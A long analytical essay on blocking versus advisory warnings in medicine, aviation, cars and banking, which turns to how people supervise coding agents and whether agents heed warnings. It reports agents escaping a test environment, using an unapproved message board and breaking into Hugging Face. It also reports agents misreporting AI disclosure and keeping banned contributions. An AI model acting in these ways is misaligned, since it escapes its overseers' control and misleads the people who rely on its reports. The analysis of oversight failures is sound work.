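Other hospitals have had better results with hard stops. In the 32 studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed, hard stops usually improved what they were meant to improve. Four of the studies compared a hard stop with a "soft stop", which lets the clinician continue after entering a reason. The hard stop was more effective in three of them, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both types of alert improved the renewal rate and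 neither worked better.

None of these comparisons measured whether hard stops cause more adverse events than soft stops. One found that a hard stop saved more money by preventing unnecessary repeat laboratory tests. Repeat tests are a favourable case for blocking because a patient who has just had a test can usually wait for the next one, whereas a patient who needs an antibiotic may not be able to wait.

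### Letting the machine act

An autopilot can prevent some TCAS advisories by changing how the aircraft flies. Airbus's TCAS Alert Prevention function makes the autopilot climb or descend more slowly as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude when there is traffic nearby. In the earlier example of a nuisance advisory, TCAS projected a gap of only about 330 feet because the airliner was climbing at 2,000 feet per minute. If the autopilot slowed the climb to 1,000 feet per minute at the same point, the projected gap would be about 920 feet, and an advisory would be much less likely.

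Some Airbus autopilots can fly TCAS advisories automatically. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested automatic responses in a simulator, along with changes to the traffic display and a training programme. Across the experiment, pilots complied throughout the advisory in 68% of runs, and for 96.6% of its duration on average. This means that in the other 32% of runs they were out of compliance for about 11% of the time, which would be about three seconds of a 30-second advisory.

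Pilots in the simulator did much better than the crews recorded by European radar, perhaps because they expected advisories and knew researchers were watching. The new displays made no significant difference. The training programme worked, and the automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance.

Automation had the opposite effect on TCAS crossing climb advisories, which call for a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. With the automatic response available, pilots complied for a much smaller share of the time these advisories were active. The manoeuvre can look like flying into danger, so pilots may have distrusted it and taken control. A pilot who does this has to undo a manoeuvre that has already begun, so an intervention that the operator can cancel may fail badly if she does not understand it.

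Cars allow a larger comparison between systems that warn and systems that intervene. Forward-collision warning alerts a driver who is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash records of cars with and without these systems.

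Cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars without it. Cars with both the warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. Crashes of this kind that injured someone fell by 20% with the warning alone and 56% with both. Adding automatic braking therefore prevented about a third of the crashes that still happened with the warning alone. A later analysis by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found reductions of 16% for the warning alone and 49% for the combination.

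Both studies compared cars that people had chosen to buy, so some of the difference could come from the drivers. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the car can brake when a driver is looking at a phone and does not react to the warning in time. Automatic braking is also easier to justify than blocking a prescription. It happens in the last second or two before an expected crash, when few drivers have a good reason to keep going, whereas a computer that blocks a prescription may lack the relevant facts.

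But Cicchino also found that cars with automatic braking were struck from behind 20% more often than similar cars without it. A car that brakes hard gives the driver behind less time to react. As on the railway, some of the risk can move from the vehicle that stops to the one that follows it.

### Delaying payments and restricting accounts

Banks face a harder problem when the customer is certain that a warning is wrong. Ruth, whose caller persuaded her to ignore the fraud warning, would probably have clicked through any number of warning screens. A delay could still help, even if it didn't convince her at once.

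Since 30 October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer is committing fraud, and must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. A blanket pause on every payment to a new recipient would not meet this test. The bank must also tell the customer about the delay.

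Delaying a payment usually harms an honest customer less than refusing it, so the bank can justify acting on less reliable warnings. A delay also gives the bank time to investigate. But the harm depends on the payment. A family buying a house could lose it if their deposit arrives three days late, while someone moving savings between accounts might not notice the delay.

The delay may not help if the fraudster has coached the customer to insist that the payment is genuine. The bank can then do little except release the money or refuse the payment.

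Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025, goes further. Police who reasonably believe that someone is about to send money to a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's accounts. The order can cover transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The government presents it as a last resort for victims whom the police, the bank and relatives have failed to convince.

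An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of six months. The customer can ask for money to pay bills and living expenses, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. These safeguards matter because the customer may be right. An adult who wants to lend money to a new partner is making a lawful choice, even if a police officer thinks it foolish, unless the partner is a fraudster.

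The case for the law is that a non-blocking warning leaves the decision to the victim's own judgement, which she is not exercising while under a fraudster's influence. Someone who has already dismissed advice from her bank, her family and the police is unlikely to heed another notice on a screen. The case against it is that officials can also be wrong, and all the harm from their mistake falls on the person who cannot use her own savings. The law limits this harm by requiring a person to judge each case, but this makes it much slower than an automatic block and unsuitable for a payment that leaves in seconds.

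### When a block is worth the obstruction

The case for a hard stop depends on how well operators already separate true warnings from false ones. Let *r* be the share of true warnings that they heed and *s* the share of false warnings that they override. As before, *p* is the positive predictive value, *L* the saving from acting on a true warning and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. If a block applies to every warning and nobody can get past it, it saves an extra *p*(1 − *r*)*L* per warning compared with a non-blocking warning, and costs an extra (1 − *p*)*sC*. Blocking is better when

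*p*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*sC*.

In the earlier example, a bank's check flags 900 frauds and 19,980 honest payments. Suppose customers heed 20% of the true warnings and 20% of the false ones. Replacing the warning with a block would stop 720 more frauds and 15,984 more honest payments, or about 22 honest payments for each fraud. The ratio is the same across all the warnings, so if customers respond at random, a block makes sense exactly when acting on every warning would.

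Now suppose customers judge warnings better, heeding 80% of the true ones and overriding 90% of the false ones. The block would stop only 180 more frauds but obstruct 17,982 more honest payments, or about 100 for each additional fraud stopped. When customers already heed most true warnings, a block can stop few additional frauds, and it obstructs every honest payment they would have correctly let through.

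Figures from the Seoul emergency department support the same conclusion. A hard stop on every alert in that sample could have corrected at most the 15 poor responses to relevant alerts. It could also have obstructed as many as 354 orders that had set off irrelevant alerts, or about 24 for each correction. A hospital would do better to reserve hard stops for the few drug combinations that are almost never justified. Even the combination in the Philadelphia trial, which Strom called one of the very few interactions that matter, was sometimes justified.

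The calculation also assumes that people accept the block. Many look for a way around it, and the log may then show perfect compliance. TechTarget describes several cases from the review by Powers and colleagues. One hospital added a hard stop to its note template to make doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy. Doctors avoided the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop.

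A third group of clinicians had to complete a pain assessment, and many took the quickest route through it even when this produced contradictory records. In such cases a block can leave a hospital worse informed than a warning would, because someone reading the record later cannot tell that an answer is false. Hospitals where clinicians were more accepting of blocks had generally involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints. One team thought clinicians had accepted its blocks because they rarely saw them.

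Railway staff have also weakened warnings they found annoying. ATSB's *Alteration of train automated warning systems* contains a confidential report that Australian train drivers regularly put stickers over the AWS buzzer to muffle it. The person who reported it had seen this across most of one operator's fleet, but one report is not enough to tell how common the practice is elsewhere. In air traffic control, Hussain and colleagues cite a 1997 crash that followed a decision to disable a low-altitude alarm because of its false alarms.

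Shortly before their train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett, the crew failed to cancel an AWS warning for a temporary speed restriction in time, and the brakes came on. Instead of letting the train stop, they shut off the automatic braking. This kept the train moving but prevented TPWS from applying the brakes at the red signal.

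## How do people who supervise software agents respond to prompts and alerts?

People who supervise software agents approve almost everything the agents ask to do. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped paying attention. More worrying, reviewers in one test caught a planted dangerous command only about one time in seven. Supervisors also receive alerts about agents already at work. Before a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI staff investigated an early alert and let the agents continue.

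### Prompts that wait and alerts that don't

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent proposes a command that deletes a folder, and a prompt shows her the command. She can allow it, reject it or turn off prompts for commands of that kind. The agent waits for her answer, so it won't delete the folder while she is away.

An approval prompt blocks the agent's action until the developer responds, so it is closer to a drug alert that makes the doctor choose a reason, or to the horn that a train driver must cancel, than to a non-blocking warning. But a drug alert appears because a rule has found a hazard, whereas a typical approval prompt appears because of the type of action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A developer who approves such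 a request is not overriding any advice, so an approval rate should not be compared with a doctor's override rate.

A monitoring alert is a non-blocking warning. Software tracks what the agents do and notifies a supervisor when their activity looks suspicious, but the agents keep working unless the supervisor intervenes.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article gave the figure as 93%. Neither article explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the rise is not good evidence that users are becoming less careful.

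Two developers can have the same approval rate even if one catches far more dangerous requests than the other. If each receives 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, a developer who reads everything might reject all ten, along with 290 harmless requests she considers unnecessary. A developer who barely looks might reject one dangerous request and 299 harmless ones. Both would have an approval rate of 97%.

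Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click without reading. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. This shows that users don't approve everything, but it is weaker evidence that they neglect individual commands, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement and users may reject one just to get a better version.

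The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. The people who most dislike prompts may therefore have made few of the decisions behind the 97% approval rate.

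### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic commissioned a more direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected six commands that auto mode had allowed.

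The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, but the testers may also have reasonably inferred from a long run of harmless requests that the next one was probably harmless too. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized the timing of the dangerous commands. If the timing was not random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

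The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6%. On the other hand, a developer who has used an agent for months has answered far more than 50 prompts.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to support making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026. In an earlier, more cautious article, Anthropic called the checker "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and reported that it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions.

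Data from real use also favour the automated checker, but less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't measure how often each kind of session was flagged. Anthropic also did not assign users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

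### How users say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The answers suggest that many people save their attention for requests that look risky. Of those who answered, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Time pressure can make people check less. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

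Anthropic's testers did not spot the risky request, although the planted command was clearly dangerous. One possible reason is that someone who skims most prompts must notice that a request is unusual before deciding to read it. Another is that people overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

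An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, also found that approval is a weak safeguard. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Letting people write rules in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than asking them to approve each one. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which meant they still had to decide when prompted.

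### One click that removes later prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after answering too many of them. People may then approve requests quickly or stop them from appearing. For *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people who used AI agents. Before the study, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

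The participants' behaviour during the study looked less extreme. With ordinary prompts, they chose "Always Allow" for 13.3% of their decisions. This is compatible with the earlier figure because it counts decisions rather than people, and one "Always Allow" click can remove many later prompts.

If a user clicks "Always Allow" to let an agent search her sales folder for a price list, the permission applies to the search tool, not the folder. The agent can later search her entire home directory without asking, and a log of her decisions would contain only the original approval, which was sensible.

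Li and colleagues designed an alternative to ordinary prompts that offers narrower permissions, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder. Participants using it granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, and the software prompted them again when the agent went beyond that permission. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred this design to ordinary prompts, but the study was small and the researchers were testing their own system.

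Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers through different permission systems. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the developer had authorised. Auto mode blocked six of these, or about 2%. It scored 89% in Anthropic's test on commands that were dangerous in themselves, but they also counted ordinary operations in the wrong place, such as deleting a folder in a different project. The developers may have welcomed some of the 291 calls, so the 2% figure does not measure missed harm. Still, a checker that detects destructive commands can miss a harmless-looking one that the user never meant to allow.

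### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

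Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from checking each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show that they supervise more closely. When an agent doesn't have to stop for approval, it can take more actions per turn, so users could interrupt a larger share of turns but a smaller share of actions. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent long before their 750th session.

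Most interruptions do not seem to be about safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories do not separate them from ordinary guidance.

Someone also has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 40.2% said they let them run with little active monitoring.

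### When agents damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and six involved both problems.

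Even a user who reads a prompt carefully may not be able to tell what she is approving. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. She would have to open the file and understand the code to know what it does.

These reports show how damage can happen, but they don't show how often, because they come mainly from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it, and there is no matching count of sessions that went well. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, while 20% to 40% of Claude Code sessions ran with full automatic approval, so the reports alone do not show that such sessions are riskier than others. The comparison is rough, because only 97 of the reports concerned Claude Code and some users may not have mentioned their settings.

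### The alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and the summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describe several times when staff or monitoring software noticed something wrong.

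| Date | What staff or software noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert reported scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal system | Staff found that agents had compromised the system and took it offline that day |
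| 19 July | An alert reported unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests, and the next day connected the activity to Hugging Face and started containment |

Monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and people saw it and investigated. The decision to take the compromised system offline came eight days after that alert. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke in between 11 and 13 July. After the alert on 19 July, containment began within about a day, but the break-in was already over.

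Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them. "Missed" is not quite right for 27 June, because staff looked into the alert and attributed the activity to a hacking test, which is supposed to produce activity that resembles an attack. The activity did come from the test, but that did not mean the agents were staying within its limits. Clinicians use similar reasoning, with the same weakness, when they override an alert because the patient has taken the drug before.

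The important alert is easy to pick out afterwards. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts staff received and how many proved harmless. OpenAI itself says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the break-in. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests, and agents regained internet access within about a day. Combining the May observations with the later alerts might have helped more, because staff who knew that agents had already exchanged messages and reached the internet would have had more reason to doubt an innocent explanation.

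OpenAI now plans to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, CyberScoop reports. Faster alerts could shorten a delay like the one in July, but on 27 June staff had the alert and decided the test could continue.

This account of the alerts is OpenAI's description of its own staff's decisions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their examination of the agents' conduct.

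### Compared with the cockpit and the clinic

Pilots go years between collision advisories, and doctors may see a handful of drug alerts in a shift. According to Anthropic, developers answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. If a developer needs ten seconds to read each prompt properly and one in 1,000 is dangerous, she would spend almost three hours reading for every dangerous command she saw. That is worthwhile if the command would erase a company's customer database, but not if it would delete a file she can restore in a minute. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in an isolated or controlled environment, which is consistent with this calculation.

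A pilot has five seconds to begin responding to a collision advisory, but an approval prompt has no deadline. The pressure to answer a prompt comes from holding up the work. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". After a monitoring alert, the agents may do harm while the supervisor investigates, so she has a deadline but doesn't know when it is. A collision advisory also gives the pilot a direction to fly, whereas OpenAI's staff had to work out what the network scan meant before they could decide what to do.

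Developers often learn quickly that they have approved something harmful. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the damage, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share who never notice is probably higher, because people do not report damage they haven't seen. Doctors can similarly miss the harm from an override when it reaches the patient weeks later. When a developer approves a harmless command without reading it, nothing goes wrong, so she comes to believe that reading is unnecessary.

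Supervisors are better placed to judge an agent's action than pilots, who must normally follow the advisory, are to judge an advisory, but worse placed than doctors, who often have more information about the patient than the software has. A developer knows what she wanted the agent to do, but she may not be able to tell from the text of a command what it will do. In the survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

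Designers can make it easier for users to judge an agent's actions by showing them the effects instead of the command. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files the agent altered, added or deleted. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before while asking the user for fewer decisions. The system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo it once the agent has read a password.

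## Do software agents heed warnings that do not stop them?

Software agents heed some warnings and disregard others, depending largely on what the warning asks them to do. When researchers told coding agents that they had skipped a required check, the agents nearly always ran it. When told that the project bans AI-written code, they nearly always left their code in place. Another agent repaired more bugs when software enforced its checks than when the agent received the same results as advice.

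### How a warning reaches an agent

A software agent works in a loop. The program around the language model, called the harness, sends the model a long text, the context, which contains the standing instructions, the user's request and a record of the work so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the context and sends it back to the model for the next action.

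A warning to a software agent is more text in the model's context. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a fault on a website and publish the fix before noon. When the agent proposes to publish, an automated check adds the line "Warning: nobody has tested this change." No sound or pop-up window sets this line apart from the thousands of others, and the model's next action depends on all of them together, including the request to publish before noon.

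The timing of the text also matters. A standing rule covers a whole class of cases and is in place before the work begins, often in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. A warning before an action concerns a step the agent has just proposed, much as a drug alert concerns an order the doctor has just placed. Feedback after a breach concerns a mistake the agent has already made but can still correct.

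Software agents sometimes break rules they have never seen, which is different from ignoring them. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) asked coding agents to fix simple faults in open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders. Each project had written rules about contributions made with AI. In 347 runs without any prompting about these rules, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule only 12 times. They committed 248 breaches in those runs, 242 of them without opening the file.

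Agents often fail to read a project's rules even when told where to find them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave agents links to a project's rules and told them to read the rules before starting. The agents tried to fetch a rules page in 29% of runs and retrieved at least some of its text in 13%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent could not handle unusual characters.

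### Rules in place from the start

The largest set of field data on standing rules comes from files such as AGENTS.md, in which developers write instructions for coding agents. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) matched these files with the changes that agents later made in the same projects. They used a language model to write a small checking program for each instruction, such as one that checks whether new function names follow the required style. They obtained results for 2,053 instructions across GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The paper reports these results by agent, not by the language model behind it.

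The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. Very few individual instructions therefore had a compliance rate near the 59.8% average. An average response rate among people can likewise hide that some always respond and others never do.

Small samples explain part of this split. Half the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, and the 540 with just one could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with three or more relevant changes, 87% were always or never followed, compared with at most 28% if agents had followed every instruction at random 60% of the time.

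Faulty checking programs could also produce an all-or-nothing pattern. Voria and colleagues examined 94 of the programs and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. A common fault was to treat an example in the instruction as the rule itself. If a developer wrote "use clear names, such as *invoice_total*", a faulty program might look for that exact name and record a failure every time. Other programs reported success whenever they found nothing to check. Voria and colleagues excluded changes that seemed irrelevant to an instruction, but any irrelevant changes they missed would have counted as compliance.

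Copilot followed 66.0% of its instructions on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Each agent worked in different projects under different instructions, so these figures do not rank the agents fairly. The data also exclude instructions that leave no trace in the finished files, such as an instruction to run a style checker before every change.

Following an instruction also doesn't prove that the instruction had any effect, since the agent might have done the same thing without it. Dang and colleagues' experiment helps separate these cases because it varied how easily agents could find the rules. They collected 823 rules from 12 projects and wrote a program to check each one. The agents then worked on 500 faults, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Kimi K2.5 in one of two harnesses.

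The researchers gave agents only the links in one condition, and in the other put all of a project's rules in a local file and told the agents to read it. The agents opened this file in 92% of runs, and their compliance with the rules that applied rose from about 57% with only the links to 66% with the file.

The effect varied with the kind of rule. These are the averages for the four models in one of the harnesses, OpenHands:

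| What the rule covers | Links only | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Programming style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Saving and describing changes | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Information for reviewers and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Compliance with style rules was already high and barely changed, probably because the models had learned common programming habits in training. Rules about saving and describing changes are more arbitrary. Django, a web framework, requires the description of each change to include the number of the reported fault, while Flask, a similar project, forbids it. An agent cannot guess which rule applies, so it gains much more from reading it.

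Kimi K2.5's results also suggest that reading the file affects compliance. In one harness, it opened the file in 43% of runs, and its compliance rose by one percentage point. In the other, it opened the file in 91% of runs, and compliance rose by five points. But reading was not enough for the rules on AI use, which typically require contributors to disclose that use. Agents broke more than two-thirds of these rules even with the file available.

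Breaking the rules did not make the agents worse at repairing faults. The share of faults they fixed changed by two percentage points or less when they had the rules. About half the breaches in successful runs left no sign in the finished work, such as failing to run the tests before saving changes, so checking only the results would have missed them.

### Reminders and feedback after a breach

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of telling an agent about the same rule. They tested four agents on 106 faults from 49 projects. The agents were OpenAI's Codex harness running GPT-5.5, the same harness running GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each fault came with a project rule that banned AI contributions, required the agent to disclose its use of AI, required certain checks, or reserved a step for a human.

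A general reminder increased disclosure by some agents but not others. The researchers added one sentence to a file that the agents load automatically, saying that contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. The share of runs in which GPT-5.5 disclosed its use of AI rose from 40% to 60%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's share rose from 17% to 31%. Claude Sonnet's stayed at 37%. DeepSeek's fell from 23% to 14%, but with about 30 runs per agent, that drop could be due to chance.

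Quoting the rule itself in the file worked better for disclosure. Three of the four agents then disclosed in 60% to 77% of runs, but DeepSeek remained at 20%. Yang and colleagues write in their summary that both the reminder and the quotation led agents to run the required checks more often, but their results show almost no change.

Feedback was far more effective for some of the same rules. When an agent finished its work but had broken a rule, the researchers sent it one message that named the clause and asked it to fix the problem. The table shows how many of the breaches each agent then corrected.

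| What the message required | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 13 of 14 | 27 of 27 | 2 of 2 | 16 of 19 |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17 of 23 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Withdraw a banned contribution | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Leave a reserved step to a human | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

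The form of a warning can strongly affect whether a software agent heeds it. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in two of 26 runs when its instructions quoted the rule, and in all 27 runs after it received feedback. The feedback came when the repair was finished, so it didn't compete with the main task. It also included a specific failure and a specific remedy. The experiment changed all of these together, so its results don't show which mattered most.

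An agent can also appear to comply without doing so. Many of GPT-5.3-Codex's failed corrections on disclosure named the wrong AI, such as Claude, and would have passed a check that only tested whether a disclosure was present. Some agents even ticked a box declaring that no AI had contributed. The same problem arises when a doctor writes "Will monitor as recommended" and no test follows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness should fill in the model's name, which it already has.

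Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to add to their work but resist instructions to undo it. The table shows this pattern clearly, but models may simply give more weight to what the user asked for. The user had asked for the fault to be fixed, and the project's rule required the agent to abandon that task, so the agent, like the Tupolev crew at Überlingen, had two conflicting instructions. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users' requests routinely overrode a model's standing instructions.

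The stakes were also lower than the word "banned" suggests. Nothing left the test environment, and the researchers counted the agent's saved changes and draft description as a submission, even though work saved on a user's computer has not yet been sent to anyone. Still, the message included an explicit request to withdraw the work, and in most cases the agent kept it.

GPT-5.5 was the most capable of the four models and never withdrew its work, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that stronger models are more stubborn. The best evidence for this comes from the two Codex models, which used the same harness. One made two withdrawals in 30 runs and the other made none, a difference that chance could easily explain. The results on leaving a step to a human are weaker still, because with no successes in nine runs, the true rate could be as high as about one in three.

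### The same checks as advice and as gates

Comparing a warning with a block requires the same checks, tasks and model, with only the enforcement changed. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with an agent that repairs software. The agent first runs a test that reproduces the bug. It uses the error message to pick the three passages of code most likely to contain the fault, and the model then writes a change.

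Two more checks follow. One confirms that the change fits the existing code and that the result compiles, meaning the computer can turn it into a working program. The other reruns the test that failed at the start. If it now passes, the system runs all the project's tests to check that the change has not broken anything else.

In the enforced version, the model can change only the passages the system has selected. If a change fails a check, the system rejects it, and the model receives the error and tries again. If the model keeps failing, the system goes back and looks for the fault elsewhere. In the advisory version, the model receives the same errors, test results and list of passages, but can ignore them.

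Meng and colleagues tested both versions on 300 bugs from a public benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent repaired about 68.3% of the bugs without any checks, 72.7% with advisory checks and 81.0% with enforced checks. The difference between the advisory and enforced versions was 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 11.1). Making the checks advisory therefore gave about a third of the improvement that came from enforcing them.

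Enforcement also cost less, at about one cent per bug compared with 3.4 cents for the advisory version. An agent that can ignore its test results may waste many attempts on the wrong part of a program. Meng and colleagues describe one case in which a version without the checks made 19 failed changes to the wrong file before its budget ran out.

The 72.7% in this experiment is the share of bugs repaired, not the share of warnings heeded, and nobody measured whether the agent did any damage. Following the advice also helped the agent complete its task, because code that does not compile cannot fix a bug. Heeding a safety warning, by contrast, often means giving up part of the task. Advice might work much less well in that situation, since agents rarely withdrew banned contributions, but Meng and colleagues did not test it.

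These checks are also a favourable case for blocking because they are rarely wrong about whether a change compiles, and a blocked agent can try again at once, unlike a patient who waits three days for an antibiotic. By the majority result of repeated runs, the agent solved 42 bugs only with the enforced version and 11 only with the advisory one. Some of the 11 may be due to chance, but enforcement can also keep the model away from the fault by confining it to the wrong three passages.

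Meng and colleagues designed the system they tested, and they compared its two versions using a single model. A repair can also pass the tests without being correct. They inspected 100 successful repairs by the enforced version, drawn from four benchmarks, and judged 78 correct and 12 too narrowly fitted to the tests. They could not decide about the other 10.

### A language model in the analyst's seat

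An organisation can also use a language model to handle warnings about other people's actions. Security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate, and a model could close the false ones before an analyst sees them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation of a large company's computer systems. Canale planted the attacks, so he knew which alerts were true.

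For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and devices involved. It could close the alert as harmless or leave it for an analyst. Canale tested two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4. Some attacks set off several alerts, so an attack counts as lost only if the model closed all of them.

| Who handles the alerts | False alerts left per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
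|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with tools to investigate | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without limits or tools, each model removed about 90% of the false alerts but also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed it an attack. In the simulation, 57% of the alerts were true, so a low positive predictive value cannot excuse this. That share is far lower for most of the human operators described earlier.

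Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 spared analysts about 44 false alerts but missed 12 attacks. This looks like a poor trade, since it is worthwhile only if missing an attack is less harmful than carrying out about four unnecessary investigations. A team that could never get through its queue might still benefit, because it would miss some of those attacks anyway.

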